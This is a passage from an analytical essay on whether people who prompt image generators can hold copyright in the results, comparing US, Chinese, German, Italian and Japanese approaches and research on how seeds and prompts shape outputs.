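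This reply makes two points. The first is that Pollock and the photographer carry out the work themselves. That difference will remain however good models become, because someone who types a description does not handle the paint. But the U.S. Copyright Office cannot rely much on it, because it agreed in its brief that authorship does not require physical creation and that using a machine does not change the standard. The second point, that these artists constrain the chance, is the important one, but this difference could disappear as models improve. The comparison with Pollock is plainly unfair for a prompt like "celadon owl pitcher", but it would be fair if a detailed prompt reduced the remaining variation to the equivalent of an inch of splash.

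*Harney* also shows that the photography cases have to be applied carefully here. Allen cited it to show that lucky timing does not defeat copyright in a photograph. The Office points out that the court did not decide this, and expressly said that the case did not involve an unusual moment the photographer happened to capture. Even if a lucky photographer does get copyright in such a picture, it is because he pointed the camera and pressed the button. A closer parallel to using an image generator would be describing an eagle taking a fish and then receiving pictures of eagles from a camera someone else had aimed.

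### Adopting an accident

Allen's strongest authority on unplanned results is *Alfred Bell & Co. v. Catalda Fine Arts* (1951), a case about engraved prints called mezzotints. The engravers had worked from paintings that were out of copyright, and a rival argued that the prints were mere copies. The appeals court disagreed, because the engravers had produced distinct versions of the paintings. Judge Jerome Frank added that even if the differences were accidental and came from a copyist's bad eyesight or "a shock caused by a clap of thunder," the copyist could adopt the variation and copyright it.

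Frank illustrated the point with a story from Plutarch. A painter who could not get the foam on a horse's mouth right threw a sponge in a rage, and the splash gave him the effect he wanted. Lee argues that if this counts as authorship, prompting must too, since people who refine an image over many rounds provide far more direction than someone throwing a sponge.

This is authorship by adoption, which Jane Ginsburg and Luke Ali Budiardjo discussed in a 2019 article on authors and machines. Lee reports that they accept adoption only if the adopter "also performed or directed the work's execution." Without that condition, a person could gain rights in someone else's expression by supplying little more than an idea and approving the outcome. They wrote before image generators reached the public. Lee treats a prompt as sufficient direction but does not know whether they would.

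The U.S. Copyright Office makes a similar distinction. It notes that a later court called Frank's remark dictum, a comment that was not needed to decide the case and so does not bind other judges. It also reads the remark as covering accidents in a person's own expression, such as the slip of the engraver's hand while cutting the plate. The Office considers Allen more like a client who approves a draughtsman's plans, or someone who cultivates a garden and claims to have authored the flowers. Allen concedes in his own motion that picking one shell from a beach may not make a person the owner of that shell.

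The legal part of this reply would still hold however much models improved. Recognising a good picture is a skill, but curators have it too, and it does not make them the artist. Better models would make adoption a weaker sign of authorship, because more first attempts would be good enough to adopt. A user who typed "love" into a perfect image generator and adopted the first result would have contributed only one word and their approval. Lee seems to accept this when he says that the images from that prompt would need further work.

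Accidents differ in whether they happen within the user's own expression. Suppose someone has fixed the figures, their poses and the lighting through a series of prompts that the model followed, and the model then adds a reflection in a window, which the person decides to keep. That is much closer to Plutarch's sponge, which hit a painting that was otherwise the painter's own. The dispute over adoption is then about how much of the rest of the picture came from the prompts.

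Lee also draws on patent law, which the Constitution authorises in the same clause as copyright. An inventor may stumble on an invention and realise only afterwards what it is, and Congress has provided that the way an invention was made cannot rule out a patent. Lee finds it odd that copyright, which the law grants automatically and on easier terms, should be stricter about how a work came about. The comparison has a weakness even apart from AI. A patent protects a useful idea, and the inventor need not have decided the exact shape of every device that uses it. Because copyright protects the particulars of a work and not its idea, it matters more where those particulars came from.

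### Directors and their assistants

Film directors can be authors without operating the camera. Allen says he worked as a director does with a cameraman, reviewing each set of four images, noting which instructions Midjourney had followed, and deciding what to keep, remove or emphasise. He estimates he spent about 114 hours, including the time Midjourney took to generate the images. He compares his 624 rounds with the Guinness record for retakes of a scene with dialogue, which is 148.

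The comparison only partly supports Allen's case. He remarks that a director who had explained a shot in every possible way and still could not get it would probably replace the cameraman. Needing four times the record number of takes suggests persistence, but it also suggests that the instructions were not working very well. Successive takes of a scene also share things like the actors, set and script, so a director who asks for the camera to move left can expect the rest of the scene to stay the same. According to the Office, Midjourney in 2022 instead started over with each prompt, though some later models no longer do this.

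Allen also points out that Sarony had assistants. The U.S. Copyright Office correctly replies that their contributions played no part in the Court's decision, but this does not refute Allen's argument. If an assistant had hung the drapery exactly where Sarony told him to, few people would think the portrait any less Sarony's. The Office's better answer is that someone directing a human can oversee the work, and the human understands the direction.

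"Understands" could mean only that the assistant responds correctly, so that asking for drapery "a little lower" produces drapery a little lower. The Office seems to mean this when it cites Midjourney's warning about grammar. A better model could meet that standard, and experiments can check whether one has. The word could also mean that the assistant has a mind that receives the direction. An objection based on that meaning would apply to any future model, but the Office would need to explain why a photographer may give effect to choices through a camera, which understands nothing.

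A more durable objection comes from the cases on commissioned work. Suppose that a future model interprets instructions as well as a gifted illustrator and tastefully supplies whatever they leave out. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, the sculptor who did this for a client became the author. A model's better understanding therefore strengthens a prompter's claim to authorship only if it makes the model follow instructions more closely. If it makes the model better at filling in what the prompt omits, the prompter becomes more like the client who lost. Both abilities may well improve together, so a picture can match its prompt more closely while the user's share of the choices in it stays the same.

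### What the Office has not explained

The Office does not say why someone who demonstrably shapes a result cannot count as directing it. It accepts that an author may use a machine, need not do the physical work, and need not foresee the outcome, and that sufficient control would make a difference. Yet the Office concludes in its brief that an author must "conceive and execute" the expressive elements, and that delegating creation to another person or a machine is not enough. If executing a work can include directing it, the Office needs to explain what a prompter who gets the intended result has failed to do. If it cannot, its rule comes close to requiring the physical work that it says an author need not do.

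The words "conceive and execute" go back to a 1965 report by the head of the Copyright Office, who asked whether a computer was merely an "assisting instrument" or whether the elements of authorship were "conceived and executed not by man but by a machine." Allen reads this to mean that the Office may refuse copyright only if the machine did both, so a person who did either would qualify. The Office reads the same words as requiring the person to do both. The 1965 sentence supports neither reading very well, because it describes two extremes and doesn't address a picture that a person conceived and a machine executed. Critics cited by IP & Media Law Updates say that the Office promises to judge such cases individually but in practice applies a categorical rule.

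Each side also cites a decision under which judges should look at the work itself and not at how its maker produced it. Allen relies on *Star Athletica v. Varsity Brands*, a 2017 Supreme Court decision, to argue that the Office should not have asked about his methods at all. The Office quotes *Meshwerks* for the same principle when it dismisses his 624 prompts as effort. Yet both sides have to argue from the process, because a generated picture does not reveal who decided what in it.

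Lee cites *Zarya of the Dawn*, a comic book whose individual images the Office declined to register, as evidence that prompts shape results. Its protagonist, Zarya, looks like the same person in twenty-four images, both in close-up and at full length. Lee argues that this could not have happened if the process were as random as the Office suggests. That is a good argument against the claim that users only get random results. But Kashtanova, the comic's creator, achieved the consistency partly by repeating the name of the actor Zendaya in the prompts, so the likeness came from a real person, through the model's training. In *Mannion v. Coors Brewing*, a case the Office cites, the court observed that a sitter's face and body are not the photographer's original work. Kashtanova therefore controlled the character's likeness without originating it, and a theory of authorship needs both control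 and origination.

Allen makes a bolder claim that would meet this objection if he could support it. He says that if Midjourney had been trained on different data and given him different pictures, he would have kept revising until he had the image in his mind. The picture's main features would then owe more to him than to the model, because they would have appeared with a different model too. Experiments on steerability could test this kind of claim by using several models, but nobody can test Allen's without his prompts. He thought the examiner's request for them was "somewhat of a trap," since the Office had set no standard for what would satisfy it and could dismiss whatever he produced as ideas. Given the Office's view of prompts, his worry was reasonable.

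## Courts and agencies that decide by the record of human choices

Courts in China, Germany and Italy accept that a person who prompts a model can be the author of its output, but they expect claimants to show which choices in the output were theirs. Jason Allen never disclosed his prompts, and these courts would probably have rejected his claim for that reason alone. The best-known example of this approach is the Beijing Internet Court's *Li v. Liu* (2023), which *Protecting AI-Generated Images as Works of Fine Art in China* (Lin, 2025) describes as the first Chinese judgment on whether AI-generated images can be copyrighted and who their author is.

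### The portrait in *Li v. Liu*

In February 2023 Li used Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, to make a realistic portrait of a young woman at dusk. He posted it on the social network Xiaohongshu and labelled it as an AI illustration. A few days later Liu used the image to illustrate a poem, without Li's permission and without the watermark. Li sued for an apology and 5,000 yuan.

To prove that the picture was his, Li gave the court a video in which he made it again. He loaded two models that other people had published, entered his prompts and a seed, and set the number of denoising rounds to 33 and the strength of the prompt's influence to 9. This produced the first image. He then made three changes, generating a new image after each. He changed the weight of one of the models to 0.75, lowered the seed by one, and added nine terms to the prompt, including "cool pose" and an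 instruction to look at the camera. The fourth image was the one Liu had used.

Accounts of the case tend to stress the size of the prompt. *Beijing Internet Court grants copyright to AI-generated image for the first time* (Kluwer Copyright Blog, 2024) counts over 150 prompts, meaning separate words and phrases. The judgment lists about 160, but some 130 of them are negative prompts, which name things the model should avoid. Li had copied all but the first eight negative terms from an online forum post, and the copied text lists bad anatomy four times. That leaves about forty terms that he chose himself, many of them about photographic style.

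The Beijing Internet Court conceded that the model had drawn nearly all the lines and colours, and that Li had not told it exactly how. It still found enough of his own contribution in the picture, for two reasons. First, he had designed the woman and her presentation through prompts and set the layout through numerical parameters. Li had explained, for example, that the proportions of the frame influence whether the model draws a close-up, a full-length figure or two people. Second, after seeing the first image, he had kept adding terms and adjusting settings until he got the picture he wanted. The judges thought this process showed his "aesthetic choice and personal judgment."

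At the hearing, Li also changed individual prompts and settings and got different pictures. The court concluded that his portrait was not a "mechanical intellectual achievement," by which it meant something that would come out the same whoever made it. But the demonstration showed only that a user's input makes a difference, not which features of the portrait Li had decided.

The three changes vary in how well they support the court's point about revision. The second gave the model a new seed, so its result was just another random draw. The third is much better evidence because Li kept the seed and other settings the same, so any difference between the last two pictures must have come from the nine added terms. This was a small controlled experiment, but the court did not compare the two pictures in its reasoning.

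The judges also considered the comparison with commissioned art that the US Copyright Office relies on. They agreed that the artist, not the client, is normally the creator, but thought this was because an artist has a will and puts their own judgment into the painting. They reasoned that a model has no free will and is not a legal person, so nobody competes with the user for authorship, and the user is working with a tool.

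The weakness of this reasoning is that it finds the author by elimination. A picture can have no author at all, so the lack of a rival does not show that the user made the choices. The court also had a policy reason, since it saw copyright as a way to encourage people to create and thought that purpose extended to people using the newest tools.

### Claims that failed for lack of proof in China

Other Chinese courts followed *Li v. Liu* and looked closely at how the claimant had worked. In Changshu, the judges logged in to the claimant's Midjourney account and reviewed his history of prompts and images, National Law Review reports. He had also edited the picture in other software. *Another Chinese court finds that AI-generated images can be protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes the Changshu ruling as the second in China in favour of such a claim. A court in Wuhan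 found for a woman named Wang after connecting her keywords to the picture, according to China Daily. Wang had argued that even if other people entered the same keywords, their images would be unique.

That argument comes close to a concession that the keywords did not determine the image, and a court in Zhangjiagang later counted the same fact against a claimant, Feng. She had used Midjourney to generate three pictures of children's chairs shaped like butterflies. She posted them online with her prompt, which asked for a jelly texture, a cute pink butterfly shape, a glass texture and a light background, and invited furniture makers to contact her. Negotiations with one group of companies failed. The companies then developed similar chairs from her published prompt, and she sued for 200,000 yuan.

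The judge asked Feng to recreate her pictures, but the same words produced something completely different, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Prompt-Generated Images Not Protected by Copyright*. The court ruled against her in March 2025, and she lost on appeal. *A Chinese court finds that AI-generated images are not protected by copyright* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that the court requires a claimant to document the process and show distinctive choices, such as refining prompts or adjusting settings to change the first output. The court also refused copyright in the prompt itself, China Law Insight notes. Feng could not stop the companies from using either the pictures or the prompt. A Shanghai court also refused copyright in prompts in another case that November, according to McCarthy Tétrault's *Copyright in AI Prompts* (2026).

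Technology's Legal Edge argues that the Chinese courts have applied one principle throughout. The successful claimants refined their images over several rounds, while Feng sought copyright in the output of a single round. This explains the results well, but it does not justify the Zhangjiagang judge's test, which was whether Feng could reproduce her chairs in court. If she had kept her seeds, she probably could have done so without deciding anything more about the chairs' shape. Her failure shows that the prompt left much open, but reproducing the chairs would not have shown that she controlled their design.

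The Beijing Internet Court became stricter about evidence. *Beijing Internet Court Requires Evidence of Creative Effort to Claim Copyright Protection* (China IP Law Update) describes a decision the court announced in September 2025, after a higher court had upheld it. A content creator named Zhou claimed copyright in a picture of a crystal cat pendant that a company had used in its promotions. The company said the two sides had worked on the prompts together. Zhou had no records from when the picture was made, so during the lawsuit Zhou used the AI software to describe the finished picture and tried to recreate it from that description. The court rejected this as an "after-the-fact simulation."

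Li's video was also made after the event, but it showed particular prompts, settings and a seed producing the exact picture. Zhou worked backward from the picture to words that might produce something like it, which anyone with a copy of the image could have done. Commenting on the case, Judge Wang Yanjie listed prompts, successive versions, sketches, and records of selections and changes as suitable evidence, and advised creators to keep detailed records as they work. In the judge's view, generating a picture takes much less intellectual effort than painting one, so courts need to look more closely at what the person did.

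### Three logos in Munich

European Union copyright law protects a work only if it reflects its author's personality through free creative choices. The Munich District Court, in *On the copyright protection of products created using generative artificial intelligence* (2026), applied this test to three logos that a man had made with an AI system. An acquaintance had copied them onto his own website.

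The judge accepted that prompting can be authorship, including when a person revises the output step by step. But the claimant must prove that the creative elements in the prompts "dominate the output" so much that the result as a whole counts as the person's own creation. Picking one of several suggestions is not enough, and neither is giving a long series of open-ended instructions, even if each one changes how the output looks.

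All three logos failed this test. The claimant wrote only two lines for one of them, a laptop with a law book floating in front of it. He wrote and tested a 1,700-character prompt for another, an envelope in front of a building with columns, but most of that prompt left the design to the AI. It asked for something modern and "distinctly original," listed several ways to suggest an alert, from waves to unfolding shapes, and specified a navy blue along with other colours "if you deem them a good fit." The judge compared the prompt to a written order to a human designer.

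The third logo combined a handshake with a ringing bell. The claimant had revised this one repeatedly, specifying, for instance, that the hand in the suit sleeve should have darker skin than the other. The judge thought such instructions had only a minor influence on a design that the AI had already shaped. Other requests, such as making the bell "look more artistic," left the AI to decide how.

The Munich judgment is the most useful of these decisions for working out what a prompt controls, because it quotes the prompts and sorts them by what they leave open, and even a long prompt can specify very little. The judge's treatment of corrections is less convincing. When the AI got the skin colour of some fingers wrong, the claimant told it to fix them, and the judge dismissed this as mere craft. Yet someone who notices a wrong detail and has it changed has a definite result in mind and is steering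 the model towards it. The judge also concentrated on how the instructions were worded and said little about whether the AI followed them, although even a precise instruction contributes nothing to the picture if the model doesn't follow it.

### Prague, Genoa and the fifteen-minute session

A claimant can also lose before the court examines the prompts in detail. In October 2023 the Municipal Court in Prague dismissed a claim over a picture of two people signing a contract, which a law firm had copied onto its website. The claimant said he had generated the picture from his own prompt, but his only evidence was his statement. The court added that a prompt might in any case be only the idea for a picture.

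On November 6, 2026, a court in Genoa refused to stop sales of trading cards, figures and stickers based on Italian Brainrot, a group of AI-generated meme characters with mock-Italian names. *Six prompts, 15 minutes, no copyright* (The Tokyo Ticker, 2026) reports that the main evidence was a reconstructed ChatGPT session for the lead character. It contained six prompts, and a seventh whose result the creator had discarded. *A battle over 'Italian brainrot' could shape who owns AI art* (Brumfiel, 2026) also reports seven prompts for Tung Tung Sahur, one of the best-known characters. Since 2025, Italian law has expressly allowed copyright in works made with AI if they result from the author's own intellectual work. The judge remarked that the session had lasted "only 15 minutes" and was not persuaded that it showed such work.

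The order is provisional, and a full trial could reach a different result. Coraggio (2026), in *Il caso degli Italian Brainrot creati con l’AI*, concludes that creators must be able to prove their authorship as well as create. But the remark about fifteen minutes is an odd reason to doubt authorship. The Munich judge held that the time and care spent on a prompt are irrelevant, and a photographer may need only a fraction of a second to take a picture. Six exact instructions could determine more of a character's appearance than a week of vague ones.

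### Japan's four factors

Japan has guidance but no court ruling on the point. In March 2024 its Agency for Cultural Affairs published a non-binding document on AI and copyright, which considers four things:

1. The content of the prompts. Detailed instructions about the expression count in the user's favour, while instructions that only convey ideas do not, however long they are.
2. The number of attempts. A high number means nothing by itself, but it can help if the user checked each output and revised the instructions in response.
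3. Selection. Simply choosing among outputs does not count.
4. Later edits. The parts that a person creatively adds or changes normally have copyright, but this does not extend to the rest of the output.

The first known attempt in Japan to enforce copyright in an AI-generated image was a criminal case. In November 2025, police in Chiba referred a 27-year-old man to prosecutors for using an image that someone else had made with Stable Diffusion in August 2024, according to Automaton's *Japan's legal experts think AI-generated images can qualify as copyrighted works*. The creator said he had given detailed instructions and entered more than 20,000 prompts, and the police decided on that basis that he owned the copyright, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026).

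The police view does not bind any court, and the figure of 20,000 comes from the creator. If it counts separate submissions, they would have taken about 333 hours at one a minute. If it counts words and phrases, as in most accounts of *Li v. Liu*, it is much weaker evidence of how often he revised the image. Under the agency's guidance, the number would matter only together with the prompts' content and how he changed them.

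A civil case may produce a clearer answer. Kansai TV reported in September 2026, in *「人類皆殺しにしかねない」元開発者が警鐘のAI*, that an Osaka company called Sai was suing a hair salon for 26 million yen. Sai uses ChatGPT and other tools to make pictures of hair models, which about 4,000 salons use in advertising. It says the defendant used AI to rework one of its pictures. The salon replies that its own AI-generated picture is similar by coincidence, and that Sai's picture has no copyright anyway. Sai's head showed reporters how he specifies a picture's purpose and mood, the model's age, sex and origin, and the hair colour. Many different faces and hairstyles would fit that description, so Sai will probably need evidence of more specific choices.

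South Korea's guidance is closer to the American position. Its authorities do not register AI output without a creative human contribution, and where a person has edited or arranged the output, the registration covers only the editing or arrangement. India may eventually have to take a position too, because Stephen Thaler, who lost his American case in the D.C. Circuit, has an application pending there. If he again presents the picture as the machine's own work, the decision may have little bearing on prompts.

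### The same picture in Washington, Beijing and Tokyo

The rulings and guidance suggest how some typical claims would fare in the three capitals. The Tokyo column is the least certain because no Japanese court has yet applied the four factors.

| What the claimant can show | Washington | Beijing | Tokyo |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short prompt and its first output | No copyright | Probably none | Probably none |
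| Li's prompts, settings and three changes | No copyright | Copyright in the picture | Uncertain, depending on how much of the expression the prompts describe |
| Hundreds of revised prompts, with a full log | None from the prompts alone | Probably copyright in the picture | Possible, if the revisions responded to earlier outputs |
| Hundreds of prompts, with no log | None from the prompts alone | Probably none, for lack of proof | Difficult to establish |
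| A generated picture that the claimant partly repainted | Copyright in the repainting | Probably copyright in the picture | Copyright in the repainting |

The US Copyright Office and the Beijing court differ mostly on the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Diverging International Approaches to the Copyrightability and Authorship of AI-created Works* (2024) points out that Li worked in much the same way as Kris Kashtanova did for *Zarya of the Dawn*. The Office and the court both recognised that the user had influenced the pictures while the model did the drawing. The Beijing court found it enough that the portrait reflected Li's intellectual input. The Office requires control over the expressive elements, so it would probably have refused to register Li's portrait even if it accepted all the Beijing court's factual findings.

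The Munich judge also disagreed with the Beijing court about the legal test, since a person's contribution can be visible in a picture without dominating it. By contrast, Feng lost in Zhangjiagang and Zhou lost in Beijing mainly because they could not prove enough.

The one real disagreement about facts is over whether revising a prompt gives the user control over the picture. The Beijing court took Li's successive changes as evidence that he was shaping the picture, whereas the US Copyright Office describes resubmitting a changed prompt as re-rolling the dice. Japan's guidance allows for both views, because revisions that respond to the previous output count in the user's favor but the number of attempts does not. If experiments showed that such revisions reliably bring a picture closer to what the user wants, the result would directly help a claimant in Japan. It would also undermine the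 US Copyright Office's dice comparison, though the Office could still say that the prompts conveyed only ideas.

Even a complete log of prompts and outputs is limited evidence of control, because a feature of the output may match the prompt by chance or because the model tends to draw it anyway. Li asked for a subject looking at the camera, for example, but portrait subjects often do so without being told. To find out what his words contributed, someone would have to run the prompt with and without them on many seeds, and Li's video contains only one image for each combination of prompt and settings.

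## What it shows that the same prompt gives different outputs

In its 2025 report, the U.S. Copyright Office says the fact that one prompt can produce many different outputs "further indicates a lack of human control." But in response to people who had compared prompting to Jackson Pollock's painting, it says that the person's degree of control matters, not whether the result was predictable. These statements are in tension, because if an author doesn't have to be able to predict the result, it is not obvious why unpredictability should count against a user.

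In its brief against Jason Allen, the U.S. Copyright Office uses variation only as a clue to where each feature of a picture came from. If a dancer's pose changes while the prompt stays the same, the prompt cannot have determined the pose. But if her dress is green in every run, the prompt still may not have determined its color, because a feature can also stay the same for reasons unrelated to the user.

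### Dividing up the variation

To measure output variance, an experimenter runs one prompt many times and compares the outputs feature by feature. Each feature needs its own scale, such as how dark the dress is or how high the dancer raises her arm. The experimenter then does the same with other prompts and splits the variance of each feature into two parts. The within-prompt variance is the average spread among outputs of the same prompt. The between-prompt variance is the spread among the averages for the different prompts. Together they make up the total, so

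prompt's share = between-prompt variance ÷ (between-prompt variance + within-prompt variance).

With invented figures, the results for the dancer might look like this:

| Feature | Between prompts | Within one prompt | Prompt's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of the dress | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Pose | 1 | 9 | 10% |

Changing the prompt changes the colour a great deal, but running the same prompt again hardly affects it. The prompt has little effect on the pose, and nine-tenths of the variation in pose comes from the random draws.

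These shares depend on the prompts in the experiment as well as on the model. If every prompt asked for the same green dress and the model always produced one, the colour would vary very little between prompts, and the formula would attribute little of the variation to the prompts even though they had fixed the colour. The shares also depend on the number of runs. With ten runs per prompt, chance alone makes the prompts' averages differ, which adds a tenth of the within-prompt variance to the apparent variance between prompts. For the pose, the between-prompt variance would come out at about 1.9 instead of 1, and an experimenter who did not correct for this would report a share of 17% instead of 10%. With only one run per prompt, an experimenter could not separate the variance between prompts from the variance within them.

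A variance of zero can also mislead, because refusals to answer can look like perfect stability. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) puts each question to a model with ten different seeds and records the variance as undefined if the model refuses to answer.

Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues applied this method to text in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026). They asked twelve language models to suggest uses for a plastic bottle. They wrote the request in ten ways, ranging from a misspelt copy of the basic version to one that gave the model a creative persona, and ran each version 100 times on each model. Software then rated the ideas for originality and counted them. The variance divided as follows. The figure for combinations, in the last column, is what remains after subtracting the other three.

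| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Particular combinations of prompt and model | 12.1% | 10.8% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

As expected, the prompts had little effect on the number of ideas, since none were designed to influence it. A user who has settled on one model can ignore the differences between models, and the prompt accounts for about 82% of the remaining variance in originality and 31% of the remaining variance in the number of ideas.

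The 82% concerns originality scores, which are not expressive elements. Two lists can earn the same score without sharing a single idea, so the figure is weaker evidence that prompts control outputs than it looks. GPT-5.1, one of the twelve models, never repeated the wording of 99.5% of its ideas. The prompts in this experiment strongly affected how inventive the answers were, much as a client can get bolder work from an illustrator by asking for it, but they did not determine most of the wording.

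### What the seed decides in a picture

Researchers can change an image model's seed and prompt separately. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) did this for 1,000 prompts, making one new version of each picture with a different seed and another with the original seed but one different style term in the prompt. Changing the seed consistently altered the picture more, on all three measures of difference.

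One style term is a small part of a prompt, so the result does not mean that seeds matter more than whole prompts. Replacing "lighthouse" with "walrus" would surely change a picture more than any new seed. But people often revise a prompt by changing only a term or two, and unless they fix the seed, the system also changes it each time. Much of the difference between the pictures then comes from the seed, though it may look like the effect of the revision. A log of Allen's prompts and images would have this problem. Li avoided it by keeping the seed the same in the last of the three changes he showed the Beijing Internet Court.

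*Good Seed Makes a Good Crop* (2024) found that, across many prompts, the seed affected where objects appeared in the picture, how large they were and how far away they seemed. Some seeds consistently produced greyscale pictures, large areas of sky or a border around the image. A program trained on the pictures could identify the seed used for each one with more than 99.9% accuracy. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a lion and a cat generated separately from the same seed often share a pose, a colour gradient or a composition, although the prompts have only the type of animal in common.

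The Supreme Court credited Napoleon Sarony with his portrait of Oscar Wilde because he chose the pose, light and arrangement. In these models, the seed strongly influenced those choices unless the prompt specified them. This supports the Copyright Office's claim that outputs vary in more than trivial details, and the evidence comes from far more pictures than the Office's examples of a cat and owls.

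The subject of a picture seems to depend less on the seed. *VisualPrompter* (2025) tested two image models with five seeds and over a thousand prompts, and the average results hardly changed from seed to seed. The paper concludes that seeds may affect layout but have little effect on content. However, it also says that using so many prompts averages out the randomness. Individual pictures can gain or lose things the user asked for even when the average stays level. *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024) found that some seeds were significantly better than others at producing the right number of objects in the right positions, so someone who asks for three singers may get three with one seed and four with another.

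### Variation at temperature zero

Setting a language model's temperature to zero often does not guarantee the same text from the same prompt, even though it should remove chance altogether.

*Prompting Science Report 1* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 198 difficult science questions, each with four possible answers. The model answered each question 100 times at temperature zero. When passing a question required at least 51 correct answers, GPT-4o did about 22 percentage points better than guessing. The advantage fell to 11 points when passing required 90 correct answers, and to 5 points, too small to distinguish from luck, when it required all 100. On nearly a fifth of the questions, the model was usually right but not always.

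The researchers also compared a polite version of the request with one that began "I order you." Overall accuracy was about the same, but on individual questions it differed by up to 61 points in one direction and 63 in the other. A person who asked each question once could not have told such an effect from ordinary variation between runs. GPT-4o is now an old model, and Meincke and colleagues expected more advanced ones to score much higher, but repeated runs are still needed.

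In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* made the cause of the variation clearer. The company ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero on Qwen3-235B, an open model from Alibaba. This produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the texts were identical for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 of them and "New York City" in the other eight. The 992 texts diverged from one another later on.

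The variation came from the way computers add. They round numbers as they go, so the order of a sum can affect its result. A computer that adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰ gets 0, because the 0.1 disappears in the rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes requests from many users in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it affects the order in which the chips add numbers. The tiny differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens ranks higher, and the rest of the biography then depends on that token.

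*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that the number and version of the chips running a model can also change its answers. The problem is worse for models that write out their reasoning first, because a small rounding difference near the start can change the reasoning that follows.

Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that they always add numbers in the same order. All 1,000 texts then came out identical. Even after some optimisation, the new version was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test on a smaller model. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the method to SGLang, a program for running language models.

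The repair removed all the variation by changing the order of some sums, but it gave the user no new choice. The prompt was still the same five words, with no mention of Queens. Variation in the output therefore doesn't show that the user lacks control. If it did, the repair would have given the user complete control of the biography.

Fixing the seed likewise makes every run produce the same pose for the dancer, so the within-prompt variance of her pose drops from 9 to 0. The prompt's calculated share of the variation in pose then rises from 10% to 100%, even though the user has added nothing to the prompt. Someone who tries fifty seeds and keeps the best picture is still only choosing among finished poses.

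### Sameness that nobody chose

Newer image models produce much less varied pictures than their predecessors, even with different seeds. *Breaking the Lock-in* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2026) tested three of the newer models, Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX.1-dev and SANA 1.5, on 1,500 prompts, generating ten pictures for each. It measured variety by converting the similarities within each set of ten into an effective number of different pictures, which was typically only about two.

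Kwon and colleagues think the sameness arises early in generation. At that stage the grid is almost pure noise and gives the network little information, so its best estimate is close to an average of the pictures that fit the prompt. They ran Stable Diffusion 3 with 100 seeds per prompt and found that one of the model's internal signals, an average taken across the whole picture, was nearly the same for every seed. The overall layout therefore tends to settle before the seed can change it much.

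To test this explanation, they weakened the signal during the early steps of generation, and layouts became more varied. For prompts that named a kind of object, the effective number of pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5 rose from 1.7 to 2.3, while the score for how well the pictures matched the prompts fell only from 0.295 to 0.290.

This is strong evidence that consistency does not measure what the user decided. The prompts were the same before and after the change, and the pictures matched them almost equally well. Anyone who inferred control from consistency would have to say that the users had lost some control over the layout, which they had never specified. If the pictures from image models keep becoming more uniform, the Copyright Office will have a harder time finding an example as striking as its twelve owl pitchers, and applicants may offer the consistency of their pictures as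 proof of control. The Office would then need a better argument than variation, although it would often still be right that the user had not chosen the layout.

Language models have defaults too. For *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models the same 100 open-ended requests, taken from real chatbot conversations, and had each model answer each request 50 times. They scored the similarity of answers using an embedding, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Identical texts score 1. A model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, even at a temperature of 1. Answers from different models also resembled each other, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two of Alibaba's models both wrote "Empower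 Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) argues that these figures make the models look more repetitive than they are. The original study compared its scores only with those for pairs of answers to unrelated requests, about 0.11, which Jiang and colleagues call just a reference for the scale. Two answers to the same request will score far higher even if their ideas differ, because they share a topic, a format and roughly a length. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20% and 32% of pairs that answered the same request with different ideas still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains.

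Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 answers from fifteen models to "Write a metaphor about time," and 80.5% of the answers included a river. They point out that people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may simply be reproducing a human habit. Nobody has yet measured how often people would give the same answer. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot but did not use it as a baseline because they suspected that language models had written most of the supposedly human answers.

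That missing comparison matters a great deal in judging whether AI makes writing more uniform, but much less in determining who chose the river. The prompt mentions only time, so the user did not choose the river, whether the model picked up the habit from Heraclitus or from somewhere else.

Suppose a second user types "Write a metaphor comparing time to a river." Both users will get rivers most of the time. Only the second user asked for one, but a measurement of variance could give nearly the same result for both. To find out what the request for a river contributed, an experimenter would have to remove it from the prompt and see what changed. Little would change in this case, because most of the answers would still contain a river.

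The test gives a clearer result when the request is unusual. Only 2.9% of the 750 answers compared time to a glacier, so a user who asks for a glacier and gets one every time has clearly changed the output. Even then, the user has supplied only the idea of the metaphor. Copyright could protect only the sentences that express it, and those may still differ in every run.

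## How much of a prompt appears in the output, and who decides the rest

In the U.S. Copyright Office's example picture of a cat, the system left out the wood that the prompt asked for and chose the cat's breed itself. The Office counts both as evidence that the user lacked control. Omitting the wood was an error that a better model could avoid, and tests of prompt adherence measure only errors of this kind. But any model has to choose a breed if the prompt doesn't name one, because a photographed cat has to look like some kind of cat.

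### Scoring a picture against its prompt

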